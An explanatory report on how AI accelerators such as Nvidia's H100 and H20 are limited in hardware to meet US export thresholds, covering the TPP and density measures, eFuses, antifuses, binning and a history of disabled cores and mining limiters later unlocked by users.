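# Limiting AI chips in hardware to meet export rules: fuses, disabled cores and configuration after manufacture

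## What export rules measure and where a chip can be limited

US export controls set ceilings on the computing performance of AI chips. A company needs a licence, which the government may refuse, to sell a chip above the ceiling to China or certain other countries. Chips below the ceiling usually don't need one. Because a new chip takes years to design, makers have mostly met these limits by disabling cores, memory or links on existing chips until the figures were low enough. Judging how well this works requires knowing what the figures measure and which parts of a chip determine them.

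The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the limits under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) justified them on national security grounds, arguing that models trained on advanced chips can help design and use weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants the chips in order to overtake the United States and its allies militarily. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November, repeats these reasons and adds cyber-espionage and disinformation.

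### The parts of an AI processor

Nearly all the arithmetic in an AI model consists of multiply-accumulates, operations that multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. Multiplying two large matrices takes an enormous number of them, and most can run in parallel. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip first built for drawing images, suits this work because it has many identical cores that run at the same time.

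Nvidia's H100 is a useful example because the company later derived restricted versions for China from it. Its die, the single piece of silicon that carries the circuits, measures 814 mm² and holds 80 billion transistors (NVIDIA, 2022). The full die has 144 cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors, or SMs. Each SM contains 128 general arithmetic units and four matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores. The Tensor Cores matter most for AI. A general unit completes one multiply-accumulate per clock cycle, whereas each of the first Tensor Cores, in 2017, completed 64 (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Each Tensor Core in the H100 completes several hundred.

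The chip stores data for its cores in layers that get larger and slower with distance from them. Every SM has its own registers and a 256 KB block of fast memory. All SMs share a level-two (L2) cache of tens of megabytes on the same die. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit outside the die but inside the same package, and hold the model while it runs. Each stack connects to two circuits on the die called memory controllers, so a maker that disables both controllers also loses the use of that stack.

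The links to other chips also matter, because a large model does not fit on one GPU, and training one can occupy thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange results. The H100 has two kinds of connection: NVLink, Nvidia's own, which carries 900 gigabytes per second counting both directions, and PCIe, the ordinary connection between a processor and its host computer, which carries 128. For comparison, the chip reads its own HBM at up to 3.35 terabytes per second, according to Glenn Lockwood's reference site.

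Every H100 has part of its die disabled. The table compares the full design with the two versions NVIDIA announced in 2022, a module for dense servers (SXM) and an ordinary expansion card (PCIe).

| | Full die | H100 SXM | H100 PCIe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMs | 144 | 132 | 114 |
| Tensor Cores | 576 | 528 | 456 |
| L2 cache | 60 MB | 50 MB | 50 MB |
| HBM stacks | 6 | 5 | 5 |

NVIDIA lists these counts without explaining the gap. The usual reason in the industry is manufacturing defects. A die this large seldom has none, and a design with twelve spare cores can still be sold if a few are defective. The flagship product, which was not made to meet export rules, therefore already has a twelfth of its cores disabled.

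### From wafer to data centre

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to make them. A foundry (TSMC for the H100) builds the circuits in layers on a silicon wafer by photolithography, etching and deposition. Regulators call such a company a front-end fabricator. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) companies offer the later steps. A foundry may also do some of these steps itself.

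The lithography machine prints one die at a time through a mask, so a die cannot be larger than the mask's image. The H100's die is close to that limit, and a standard wafer fits only about sixty. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, gets around the limit by joining two dies in one package.

When the wafer is finished, a tester lowers fine probes onto each die, runs test patterns and records which blocks work. A saw then cuts the wafer apart. Good dies go on to packaging, where a machine mounts each one next to its HBM stacks on a base that wires them together. The packaged part goes through a final test at full speed and temperature, because some faults appear only under those conditions and the processor and memory have not run together before. The manufacturer then solders it to a board. In a typical server, eight SXM modules share a baseboard with switch chips that join their NVLink connections.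 Nvidia designed the H100 generation so that further switches could connect up to 256 GPUs.

### Total processing performance and performance density

The US control list has an entry for advanced AI chips, numbered ECCN 3A090, and a technical note to it defines the two measures on which the limits rest. In the wording of January 2025, in the Federal Register (2025), they are:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

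performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in mm²

Total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The formula includes the 2 because datasheets count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so a datasheet figure in teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second) only needs to be multiplied by the bit length. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers and add the results in 32 bits for accuracy, and these operations count as 16-bit.

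For the H100 the datasheet figure is about 989 teraflops at 16 bits (NVIDIA's launch estimate was a round 1,000). It follows from the parts. The SXM version has 132 SMs with four Tensor Cores each, its clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second in this kind of work, and each Tensor Core performs 1,024 operations, or 512 multiply-accumulates, per tick:

132 × 4 × 1,024 × 1.83 billion ≈ 989 trillion operations per second

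TPP ≈ 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

performance density ≈ 15,800 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

Each SM therefore contributes about 120 points of TPP. A maker can reach the same lower total by removing SMs, cutting the number of operations each Tensor Core performs per clock cycle, or slowing the clock.

Multiplying by bit length usually keeps a chip's TPP about the same whichever number format is used to calculate it. Hardware that handles 16-bit numbers can usually handle twice as many 8-bit ones in the same time. The H100, for example, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 989 trillion at 16, and multiplying each figure by its bit length gives roughly 15,800. The note's example is a chip with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16, which has a TPP of 4,800 either way. Without the multiplication, a chip's headline figure would double every time its maker added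 a shorter format, with little change in the silicon. Measures of chip progress can have the same problem. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise "Huang's law", a popular rule of thumb named after Nvidia's chief executive, for comparing 16-bit figures on old chips with 4-bit figures on new ones, which makes progress look nearly twice as fast as they find it to be.

The cancellation is not exact for every format. At 64 bits, which scientific computing needs but AI mostly does not, NVIDIA estimated at launch that the H100's Tensor Cores would reach 60 teraflops, which gives a TPP of only 3,840. When formats give different TPPs, the highest one counts, so a chip cannot get under a limit by being slow at formats nobody uses for AI.

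Recent Tensor Cores can skip some multiplications when at least two of every four consecutive numbers are zero, and datasheets often list the doubled speed that results. BIS counts only the speed on "dense" matrices, without this skipping. Using the doubled speed for the H100 would wrongly give a TPP of nearly 32,000.

The applicable area for performance density includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the raised kind that all leading processes have used for years. Older planar dies do not count, so a maker cannot lower the ratio by adding a cheap one to the package. The definition makes no exception for disabled circuits, so cores that the maker has turned off still count towards the area.

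Both measures give a theoretical maximum that no real workload reaches. Analysts at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, note that this figure assumes perfect cooling, data already waiting in the registers and no delay from memory. The assumption about memory is optimistic and becoming more so. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit performance in Nvidia's best data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth has doubled only about every 3.3 years.

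TPP does not account for memory, and the H200 is the clearest example. This later Nvidia product has the same GPU as the H100 but better memory. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists 141 GB of memory and 4.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth for the H200, compared with 80 GB and 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100. Both chips have a TPP of 15,832. The H200 is better for any task limited by memory, but neither TPP nor performance density reflects the difference.

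The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also defines "total DRAM bandwidth" as the data rate between the chip and all its attached memory, and "interconnect bandwidth" as the rate over all the chip's inputs and outputs in both directions, excluding connections to other chips in the same package. By that definition, the H100's interconnect bandwidth is about 1,030 gigabytes per second, counting NVLink and PCIe together. Any memory traffic that does not count as interconnect bandwidth must count as DRAM bandwidth, so a maker cannot leave it out of both.

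Since November 2026, BIS has also counted the combined TPP of whole facilities. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a licence requirement for chips bound for data centres that supply more than 12,000,000 TPP (about 758 H100s) to companies headquartered in China and other embargoed countries.

### When a maker can impose a limit

A chip can acquire a limit in the design, after fabrication, or in use.

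A maker can limit a chip in its design by drawing fewer cores, narrower links or fewer memory controllers. For a regulator this is the strongest kind of limit, because nobody can switch on a circuit that does not exist. But the maker needs a new set of masks and a new round of testing for a product that only some customers want and that the next rule change may make unsaleable. A smaller design also does little to reduce performance density, because the die area shrinks along with TPP. Suppose Nvidia wanted half the TPP of an H100. If it disabled half the enabled SMs on the existing die, TPP would fall to about 7,900 and density to about 9.7. If it drew a new die with half of everything, density would stay near 19.4. A rule that limits density therefore favours disabling cores on a large die over designing a smaller one.

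A maker can limit a chip at several points after fabrication. At wafer test, it learns which blocks work and can disable the faulty ones, along with any number of working ones, by altering tiny fuses on the die. At packaging, it decides how many HBM stacks to mount. At final test, it can fix the permitted clock speed. The choice of board then determines which of the chip's links have something to connect to. Makers can thus turn one die into several products at little extra cost, and they were doing so for other reasons long before export rules. CSET reports that after the controls of October 2022, GPU designers disabled interconnect channels and computation cores to make versions for China.

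A foundry cannot see such decisions in advance, because the wafer for a restricted chip may be identical to the wafer for an unrestricted one. Under BIS's January 2025 text, a foundry or packaging company that exports an advanced logic chip must therefore presume that the chip is controlled. It can overcome the presumption with a statement of the chip's TPP and density from an approved designer. It can also do so by showing that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, if certain conditions on who packages the chip and where are met. The foundry may estimate that number from the die's area and the transistor density of the manufacturing process, so disabled cores count in full. The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for designers in some countries.

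Once a chip is in use, software can limit its performance. Firmware, the low-level code that a chip loads when it starts, can cap the clock speed or leave working cores idle, and so can the driver, the program through which the host computer controls the GPU. A licence could also limit performance if the chip were built to check for a signed permission before running at full speed. Such limits are easy to impose and revise, but anyone who can replace the software may be able to remove them.

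The definition of TPP does not make clear how a firmware cap should count. BIS asks for the rate at its "maximum value theoretically possible", which seems to describe the silicon, but then assumes this is the highest value the manufacturer claims for the product. Practice is fairly settled for cores disabled in manufacture, and the usual TPP for the H100 counts its 132 enabled SMs and leaves out the other twelve. A chip is a harder case if its idle cores all work and an update alone could bring it to full speed.

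Intel's 2021 Alder Lake processors contained circuits for an extended set of vector instructions (operations on many numbers at once) that the company decided not to offer. Intel first disabled the circuits in microcode, a form of firmware inside the processor, and later disabled them physically with fuses.

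## Fuses and the sale of one die as several products, to 2022

The fuses that Intel used on Alder Lake come from a technique that memory makers adopted decades ago to make faulty chips usable. A memory chip holds millions of identical cells, and one bad cell could make the whole chip unsaleable. Makers therefore add spare rows and columns, and record on each chip which spares replace which faulty parts. They store this record in fuses, which take up very little room and keep their data without power because each one holds a bit in the physical state of a tiny piece of the chip. Processor makers use the same kind of record to list the cores that a chip must leave off, and it can list working cores as well as faulty ones.

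### Links cut by laser

IEEE's *Chip Repair* outlines the original method of chip repair, which uses thin metal strips called links. A probe station tests the memory while it is still on the wafer and lists the addresses that fail. A laser then cuts the links that connect the faulty elements to the rest of the circuit. A cut link no longer conducts, so a small sensing circuit can tell it from an intact one by its resistance. A latch, a circuit that holds one bit, stores the result while the chip has power.

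The maker can check the cuts optically. Smart and Stewart (1987), in *Laser Processing For Application Specific Integrated Circuits (ASICs)*, reported a programming yield of 90% or more on a chip with 100,000 links when they included this inspection. Cutting a link makes it explode, which is hard to control. *Link explosion in laser programmable redundancy for one mega-bit DRAM repair* (1987) describes several explosion patterns in memory chips and how they affected the repair success rate. Semiconductor Digest shows a failed cut in an aluminium link, with a crack at the lower corner and metal debris around it. Copper, which replaced aluminium in most chip wiring, is harder to cut because it melts at a higher temperature and its links are thicker.

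Links also take up a lot of room. A laser cannot cut links packed much more closely than the wavelength of its light, which is about one micrometre for the infrared lasers in common use. *Green wavelength laser processing of memory metal fuses* (Lee, Griffiths and colleagues, 2006) put the practical limit for infrared at one link every two micrometres, and halved that spacing by using green light. Designers must also leave space around each link, because a misaligned beam could cut its neighbour, and they usually need a cavity to catch the debris, as IBM engineers explained in *Product specific sub-micron E-fuse reliability and design qualification* (2003). The laser needs a clear path to the die, so the maker has to cut every link before packaging and cannot use links to repair faults that appear only at final test.

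### eFuses

An electrical fuse, or eFuse, avoids these problems because the chip's own wiring delivers the current that changes it. Kothandaraman, Iyer and Iyer, of IBM and Infineon, described the design in *Electrically Programmable Fuse (eFUSE) Using Electromigration in Silicides* (2002). Their fuse is a narrow strip of polysilicon, the silicon used for transistor gates, with a thin layer of cobalt silicide on top. The cobalt silicide conducts well, so it carries nearly all the current. The strip is 1.2 micrometres long and joins two wider contacts.

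To blow the fuse, a transistor beside it switches on a current of about 10 milliamperes for 200 microseconds, which heats the strip to roughly 850 °C. Electrons flowing through a hot conductor push its atoms along, an effect called electromigration that chip designers normally try to prevent because it wears out wires. In the fuse, it moves cobalt from the negative end of the strip towards the positive end and leaves a gap in the silicide. The polysilicon under the gap conducts fairly well while hot, so the current keeps flowing and moves more cobalt. Once the strip cools, the polysilicon conducts poorly, and the resistance is a few million ohms, up from about 120.

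Kothandaraman and colleagues confirmed the explanation by reversing the current, which moved the gap to the other end. X-ray analysis found practically no cobalt in the gap and a surplus at the opposite end. They also made the negative contact larger than the strip, which keeps the contact cooler. The resulting steeper change in temperature makes more cobalt move.

The pulse has to be the right strength. When Kothandaraman and colleagues raised the control voltage, the strip broke in the middle within 1 to 5 microseconds. A broken strip also has a high resistance, but the group warned that thermal rupture gives inconsistent results and that the resistance can drift as the chip heats and cools. A pulse that is too weak leaves an incomplete gap, and the sensing circuit may then misread the fuse. *Reliable electrical fuse with localized programming* notes that the outcome is sensitive to small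 variations in manufacturing and supply voltage. Reading also carries a slight risk, because a current strong enough to move atoms will gradually alter fuses that should stay intact. Makers guard against these failures by reading every fuse back after programming, and some add spare fuses and error-correcting codes, which are extra bits that let the chip find and correct a wrong one.

IBM announced in 2004 that it was using eFuses in production, including in its POWER5 processors. According to the announcement, reproduced by Design & Reuse as *IBM introduces chip morphing technology*, a chip could be altered several times, even after packaging and sale. Each fuse can be programmed only once, so every further change uses more fuses.

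The fuses soon became much smaller and faster to program. *A compact eFUSE programmable array memory for SOI CMOS* (2007) reports a programming time of 20 microseconds. *A 1.25um2 Cell 32Kb Electrical Fuse Memory in 32nm CMOS* reports half a microsecond, 1/400 of the time needed in 2002. Its cells are 1.25 µm² each, so 32,768 of them, one per bit, take up about 0.04 mm². One bit for each of the H100's 144 SMs would take up a negligible part of its 814 mm² die.

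### Antifuses

An antifuse starts as an insulator and becomes a conductor when programmed. *A Novel Embedded OTP Memory Bit Cell Based on Oxide Breakdown* (Lipman, 2009) describes a version that Lipman's company, Sidense, made from an ordinary transistor. A thin layer of oxide separates the transistor's gate from the silicon below, and normally almost no current crosses it. A pulse of about 5 to 8 volts, far above the transistor's normal operating voltage, breaks down the oxide and leaves a permanent conducting path. The current through the gate rises by a factor of up to 10,000, and the sensing circuit detects the difference. Like IBM's eFuse, this antifuse needs no extra manufacturing steps.

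The typical failure is a "soft" breakdown, in which the oxide leaks a little but no solid path forms. Oxide layers vary, so each cell needs its own programming time, according to Design & Reuse's *Importance of Dynamic Programming for Achieving Hard Breakdown in Anti-Fuse Technology*, an article by a vendor that sells a remedy. The patent *Semiconductor structure with anti-efuse device* adds that a programmed oxide antifuse may return to a high resistance. Patents tend to stress the faults of the technology they are meant to replace, and newer results are better. TSMC's 5-nanometre version, described in *A 16Kb Antifuse One-Time-Programmable Memory*, has fewer than one wrong bit in a billion and retains its data for ten years at 125 °C.

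### From wafer test to a disabled core

The process of disabling a core after testing is much the same for every kind of fuse. IBM's *Partial good integrated circuit and method of testing same*, a patent granted in 2009, describes it for chips with many identical blocks. The tester first checks the circuits that every version of the product needs, then checks each repeated block and writes the failures to a file. If too many blocks fail, it marks the die as scrap. Otherwise the file determines which fuses to blow. The tester can blow electrical fuses itself, but laser links need a separate machine. Afterwards the tester reads the fuses back and repeats the tests, ignoring the blocks in the file. It runs much the same test again after packaging. To meet an export limit this way, a maker only has to add working cores to the file.

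The tester must attribute each failure to the right block, which is difficult when a fault in one core can show up in the outputs of another. *Yield-oriented design-for-test in power-switchable cores* (Trock, Bader and colleagues, 2021), an Amazon patent, solves this by dividing each core into a large part that the chip can switch off and a small surrounding part that always has power. The tester checks the whole core, then the surrounding part alone, and then the connections between cores. If only the whole-core test fails, the fault is in the switchable part and the maker can disable that core. If the surrounding part or a connection is faulty, the maker has to discard the die.

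Each die's record must also stay with it after the saw cuts the wafer apart. In Micron's *Method in an integrated circuit (IC) manufacturing process*, the tester writes a unique number into fuses on every die and stores a map of the good and bad dies. After assembly, it reads the number again and looks up the die on the map, which catches parts that took the wrong route through the factory.

Chips still sometimes ship with the wrong number of working units. In 2025 Nvidia admitted that under 0.5% of certain graphics cards had one fewer working unit for the last stage of drawing an image than specified, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia explains the missing ROPs*. The faulty chips had passed inspection. Under an export rule, leaving too many units on would be the more serious mistake.

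A chip copies its fuse values into ordinary registers each time it starts. IBM's patent uses a shift register, a chain of one-bit stores that passes the data along to the circuits that need it. *Apparatus and Method for Repairing Cache Arrays in a Multi-Core Microprocessor* (Henry, Gaskins and Jain, 2015), a patent application from the processor designer VIA, describes a chip in which one core reads and decompresses the fuse data for all the others.

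The copied bits then act on the core in up to three ways:

- **Routing.** Nickolls (2005), in *Defect tolerant redundancy*, an Nvidia patent, described a chip that has nine identical blocks and needs eight. Switches called multiplexers sit before and after the blocks. If the fourth block is faulty, they send its work to the fifth, the fifth's work to the sixth, and so on.
- **Clock.** The chip stops the clock signal to the disabled block. Without it, the circuits no longer step from one operation to the next.
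- **Power.** The chip disconnects the block from its supply, which prevents a short circuit in a faulty block from wasting current.

AMD's *Selective deactivation of processor cores in multiple processor core systems*, a patent filed in 2007, describes a controller that checks a core's fuse, stops the core's clock and then lowers its voltage to almost zero. The clock stops first so the core cannot carry out stray operations as the voltage falls. Earlier designs left disabled cores at the low voltage used for starting up, where they continued to leak power.

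An unpowered block could still disturb its neighbours if its output wires drifted to arbitrary values. Trock and colleagues therefore put gates on those wires to hold them at safe values. For example, a wire that signals requests stays at zero, which means "no request".

The same methods work for other parts of a chip. A designer can cut off a slice of cache and spread its addresses over the remaining slices, or leave a link's transmitters and receivers without clock or power.

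Nvidia has not published how it disables SMs in the H100. Its patent, which Nickolls filed in 2003, shows that the company had worked out a suitable method by then, but Nvidia may not have used that method in any product. More direct evidence comes from envytools' *PFUSE*, part of an unofficial community project that documents Nvidia GPUs. For GPUs sold from about 2006 to 2010, it lists one fuse register for disabling groups of cores and another for disabling memory partitions. According to *PFUSE*, the settings are fixed at the factory and software cannot override them. The H100 probably works in a similar way, but that is an inference.

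Whether a limit is permanent also depends on the circuits between the fuse and the core. *Method and apparatus for in-system redundant array repair on integrated circuits*, another IBM patent, describes a selector that can feed the memory arrays data from outside the chip instead of from the fuses. This is useful for repairs in the field, but a similar selector on a core's disable signal would let anyone who controlled it undo the limit without changing a fuse. Makers need such bypasses during development and can disable them before sale. Switchbrew, a community site about Nintendo's Switch console, documents a bypass in the console's Nvidia processor that works only while a fuse marked "production mode" is intact.

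Software can also switch off a core using the same circuits. AMD's controller accepts either a fuse or a software setting. A reply on Nvidia's developer forum, in *Does GPC/TPC support Power Gating Switch in the GPU?*, confirms that users of its Thor chip can cut power to groups of GPU cores with a software mask. A core does no work whether software or a fuse disables it, so a performance test alone cannot show whether a limit is fixed or set in firmware.

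### Choices made at packaging

Some limits do not involve fuses. For example, the packaging company can leave out an HBM stack. The buyer can hardly add it later, because each stack exchanges data over more than a thousand parallel lines, through contacts far too small to solder by hand, and the work would have to take place inside a finished package.

The package also determines which of the die's links reach the outside. If the package's wiring leaves out some of a link's contacts, the circuits on the die remain intact but have nothing to send data to. The maker can instead leave the contacts unconnected on the circuit board, which is easier to reverse because a new board could restore the connection without changing the package.

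An option pin is a contact that the packaging company or board maker wires either to the supply voltage or to ground. The chip checks the pin's voltage when it starts and uses it to select a mode, so one die can be sold as two products without blowing a fuse. A wire inside the package is difficult to reach, but anyone who can solder may be able to change a connection on the board.

The wiring of a circuit board can disable a whole core. Intel's *Hard Processor System Technical Reference Manual* (2024) explains that customers turn off unused cores in the Agilex 5, a chip that combines processor cores with programmable logic, by connecting the cores' power lines to ground. The die has no switch for this. Intel offers the method as a way to save power, and a customer can restore the cores by changing the board.

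A regulator would therefore need to know where a maker has applied a limit as well as how low the limit is. An X-ray or an opened package shows how many memory stacks are present, but checking fuses usually means relying on the chip's own readout or the maker's word.

### Binning

Nickolls wrote that processing errors become much more likely as a die gets larger, and that a wafer holds fewer large dies. He proposed sorting dies by the number of working blocks, a practice called binning, which turns one design into a range of products. A die with every block working goes into "Bin 1" and sells at the highest price, one with a single faulty block goes into "Bin 2", and so on. The maker scraps any die with fewer than a minimum number of working blocks.

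In practice, a maker chooses a few core counts to sell and turns off working cores on any die that has more than its product calls for. It could in principle sell every die with all its working blocks enabled, but tracking so many variants is costly and difficult, according to IBM's patent.

A maker that can disable smaller parts of a chip also loses less working silicon with each defect. SemiAccurate, a trade site that was often scathing about Nvidia, reported that the company had planned its GF100 chip with 512 arithmetic units but launched it in 2010 with 480, with no 512-unit version on sale. The site later argued that having to disable large blocks at a time had hurt Nvidia badly in that generation, and that Nvidia's GK104 chip allowed smaller cuts.

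### How much working silicon a cut disables

The share of dies that a maker can sell is its yield. Makers keep their defect rates secret, so the following example is illustrative. It assumes 0.1 defects per square centimetre, scattered at random, on a die the size of the H100's (8.14 cm²). The share of dies with no defect at all is:

e^(−0.1 × 8.14) = e^(−0.814) ≈ 44%

A wafer of sixty dies would then yield about 27 perfect ones. Suppose that the 144 cores fill half of the die's area and that the product needs only 132 of them. The other half must still be free of defects, which has a chance of e^(−0.407), or about 67%. The half with the cores has 0.4 defects on average, and fewer than one die in a trillion would have more than twelve faulty cores. The maker can therefore sell about 67% of its dies, or 40 from the same wafer.

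Nearly all the gain comes from the first few spare cores:

| Cores the maker may disable | Saleable dies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44.3% |
| 1 | 62.3% |
| 2 | 66.0% |
| 3 | 66.5% |
| 12 | 66.6% |
| 66 | 66.6% |

Disabling 66 cores instead of 12 makes almost no additional dies saleable, because the remaining losses come from defects outside the cores. This would still be largely true in a factory with five times as many defects. Only 2% of dies would be perfect and 13% saleable, but fewer than one in a million would have more than twelve faulty cores.

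This simplified example probably overstates the losses outside the cores, since the H100 also ships with a sixth of its L2 cache disabled and one of six memory stacks missing. It also leaves out cores that work but run too slowly or leak too much power. And the H100's SMs sit in eight groups of eighteen, so a defect in a group's shared circuits could disable all eighteen. The die would then have 126 SMs, too few for the SXM version. But the PCIe version needs only 114, so Nvidia could already sell such a die without introducing a version with fewer SMs. These complications may help explain why Nvidia allows for twelve spare SMs when three would be enough in the simple model.

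Data on disabled cores are rare, but Intel's Xeon Phi x200 is an exception. The processor has 76 cores in 38 pairs, and Intel sold it with 64, 68 or 72 enabled. Any user can find out which are disabled by reading the active cores' identification numbers and looking for gaps. *Disabled Core Patterns and Core Defect Rates in Intel Xeon Phi x200* (2021), from the University of Texas at Austin's computing centre, analyses 4,200 of the 68-core chips, each with four pairs disabled.

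Four positions on the die were disabled far more often than the rest. Intel seems to have treated them as spares, which it enabled only when a pair elsewhere was faulty. A disabled pair in any other position therefore pointed to a defect. About 1,290 of the chips had only the four spares disabled, and so showed no sign of a defect elsewhere. The centre estimated an average of 1.36 defective pairs per chip, including those hidden among the spares, and found the pattern broadly consistent with random, independent defects. On average, then, between two and three of the four pairs that Intel disabled on each chip would have worked. Only about 1% of chips would be expected to have more than four defective pairs.

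This was ordinary binning, with about a tenth of the cores turned off. An export limit can require turning off many more. The H20, a version of the H100 that Nvidia later made for China, has 78 of the die's 144 cores (SMs) enabled. In the example above, an average die would have less than one faulty core among the 66 that Nvidia turns off. Turning off so many cores also saves almost nothing in manufacturing costs, because each H20 takes up as much of the wafer as a full H100.

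## How earlier limits on chips held up, to 2022

Buyers of cheaper chips were trying to switch disabled cores back on long before export rules existed. The products below went on sale by 2022, except for one mining board that appeared around 2023. The most informative defeat of a limit did not come until 2026.

### AMD's disabled cores

AMD made the three-core version of its Phenom II desktop processor by disabling one core on a four-core die. On 23 February 2009, about two weeks after the chip went on sale, TechPowerUp (2009) reported that a Korean enthusiast had restored the fourth core. This took almost no effort, because a setting that some motherboards already offered for another purpose also re-enabled it. Tom's Hardware's *Phenom II* listed the three-core chip at $135 and a four-core one at $190.

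The motherboard setting that re-enabled the disabled core did not work for everyone. TechPowerUp explained that the core had to be free of defects, the motherboard needed a particular AMD support chip, and the processor had to come from certain production batches. It is unclear how AMD disabled the core. A motherboard setting cannot repair a blown fuse, so the limit must have depended at least partly on something that firmware could override.

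Some of these cores were faulty, but many worked. AnandTech argued that as manufacturing improved, there should have been enough good dies to make the two-core version unnecessary, yet it stayed on sale. According to Tom's Hardware's *Meet Zosma*, Asus was the first motherboard maker to offer unlocking as a feature, and others followed. ASRock, another motherboard maker, tried unlocking 16 samples of a four-core chip with two disabled cores, and six of the samples ran with all six cores.

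An enthusiast's program could restore some of the disabled compute units, AMD's equivalent of SMs, on several Radeon graphics cards. TechPowerUp suspected that the program had limited success because AMD disabled some units through firmware and cut others off with a laser. If so, the program overcame only the firmware limits. But some of the units that stayed off were defective, so not every failure is evidence that laser cutting works.

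The BC-250, a cryptocurrency mining board, carries a version of the PlayStation 5's processor with 24 of its 40 compute units enabled. The limit is not in fuses, according to Hackaday's *Re-Enable All Compute Units On The PS5-like BC-250 Cryptomining Card*, and owners have since lifted it with software. Klotz reported for Tom's Hardware that they can choose 32, 38 or 40 units, depending on how many work on their chip.

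### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021 cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards faster than Nvidia could make them. Nvidia responded in February with Lite Hash Rate, a limiter that roughly halved the speed at which a card could mine Ethereum. It was introduced on the RTX 3060 and later extended to most of the range. Harmer (2022) explained in *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined* that Nvidia also wanted to steer miners towards its dedicated mining cards.

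Nvidia said that the driver, firmware and chip authenticated one another, so replacing one would not remove the limit. In the press, Harmer called the limit a "firmware fudge", while PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* called it hardware-based.

Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining first failed when Nvidia itself released a driver without it, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Nvidia then introduced a revised limiter, but in August 2021 NiceHash, a company that supplies mining software, restored about 70% of full mining speed. Some miners got around the limit by mining two currencies at once, as ForkLog described. This worked because the limiter slowed one recognisable kind of work and left the chip's capacity intact. It would not have helped if Nvidia had disabled part of the chip.

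The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported that on 7 May 2022 NiceHash announced a complete bypass of the limiter for most cards. Users only had to install a program, which raised an RTX 3080 Ti from 80 million to nearly 117 million hashes (mining guesses) per second. An earlier "unlocker" had been malware, but TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance* reported that several outlets had confirmed that this one worked. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported that later that month NiceHash reached 90% of full mining performance on the two remaining models, which had a newer version of the limiter.

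The limiter lasted about fifteen months and was only partly effective for the last nine. That may have been good enough for Nvidia, because Ethereum abandoned mining in September 2022. An export limit has to last as long as the chip is useful, which is usually several years.

### The CMP 170HX

Nvidia's most powerful mining card, the CMP 170HX, came out on 1 September 2021 at $4,299, according to TechPowerUp. It uses the same GA100 die as the A100, then Nvidia's best data-centre GPU. Nvidia had to stop customers from using the card as a cheap A100 without making the card worse at mining. Ethereum mining needs integer arithmetic and fast memory, so Nvidia left those mostly intact and restricted nearly everything else.

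An enthusiast's review, *All GB/s without FLOPS*, measured the card's performance in 2023. The card performed 0.39 trillion 32-bit operations per second when it used combined multiply-add instructions, although its 70 enabled SMs should have reached 25 trillion. It read its memory at about 1,355 gigabytes per second, nearly as fast as an A100. Nvidia had also limited the usable memory to 8 GB, disabled NVLink and cut PCIe to under one gigabyte per second. TPP, the measure later used in the export rules, also counts multiply-accumulates, so the card had very little of the performance those rules would measure but kept almost all of its memory bandwidth.

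Part of the limit was easy to avoid. Programs ran much faster if they replaced the combined instruction with separate multiplications and additions, which ran at 6.25 trillion operations per second. A fluid simulation rewritten this way reached 90% of an A100's speed. This did not help much with AI, because the Tensor Cores seemed to contribute nothing. The reviewer thought modified firmware was unlikely to work, since the chip accepts only firmware with Nvidia's signature. One of the two PCIe limits was visible on the circuit board, where Nvidia had left out some small components, but the reviewer could not tell whether the other was in fuses or firmware. As late as May 2025, *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) described full recovery as only a theoretical possibility.

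In June 2026, Jon Pry, a researcher at Arizona State University, found a flaw in the GPU's security processor that let software override limits set by fuses, according to KOCPC's *Best-value modded AI card appears!* (2026). KOCPC's figures are unreliable, since it calls a rise from 0.39 to 94 trillion operations per second a 31-fold increase. A user's measurements from July, posted on Nvidia's developer forum in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, are more plausible. Eight unlocked cards averaged 12.6 trillion 32-bit operations per second, 32 times the original figure, and their Tensor Cores reached 163 trillion at 16 bits. Each card had 64 GB of usable memory, and together they ran a language model with 744 billion parameters. Only 8-bit arithmetic was still heavily restricted.

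By September, Krohn was presenting the unlocked card at a hacker conference (Krohn 2026, *FACEB13D exploit*). Owners needed only a free program to unlock the card, without opening it.

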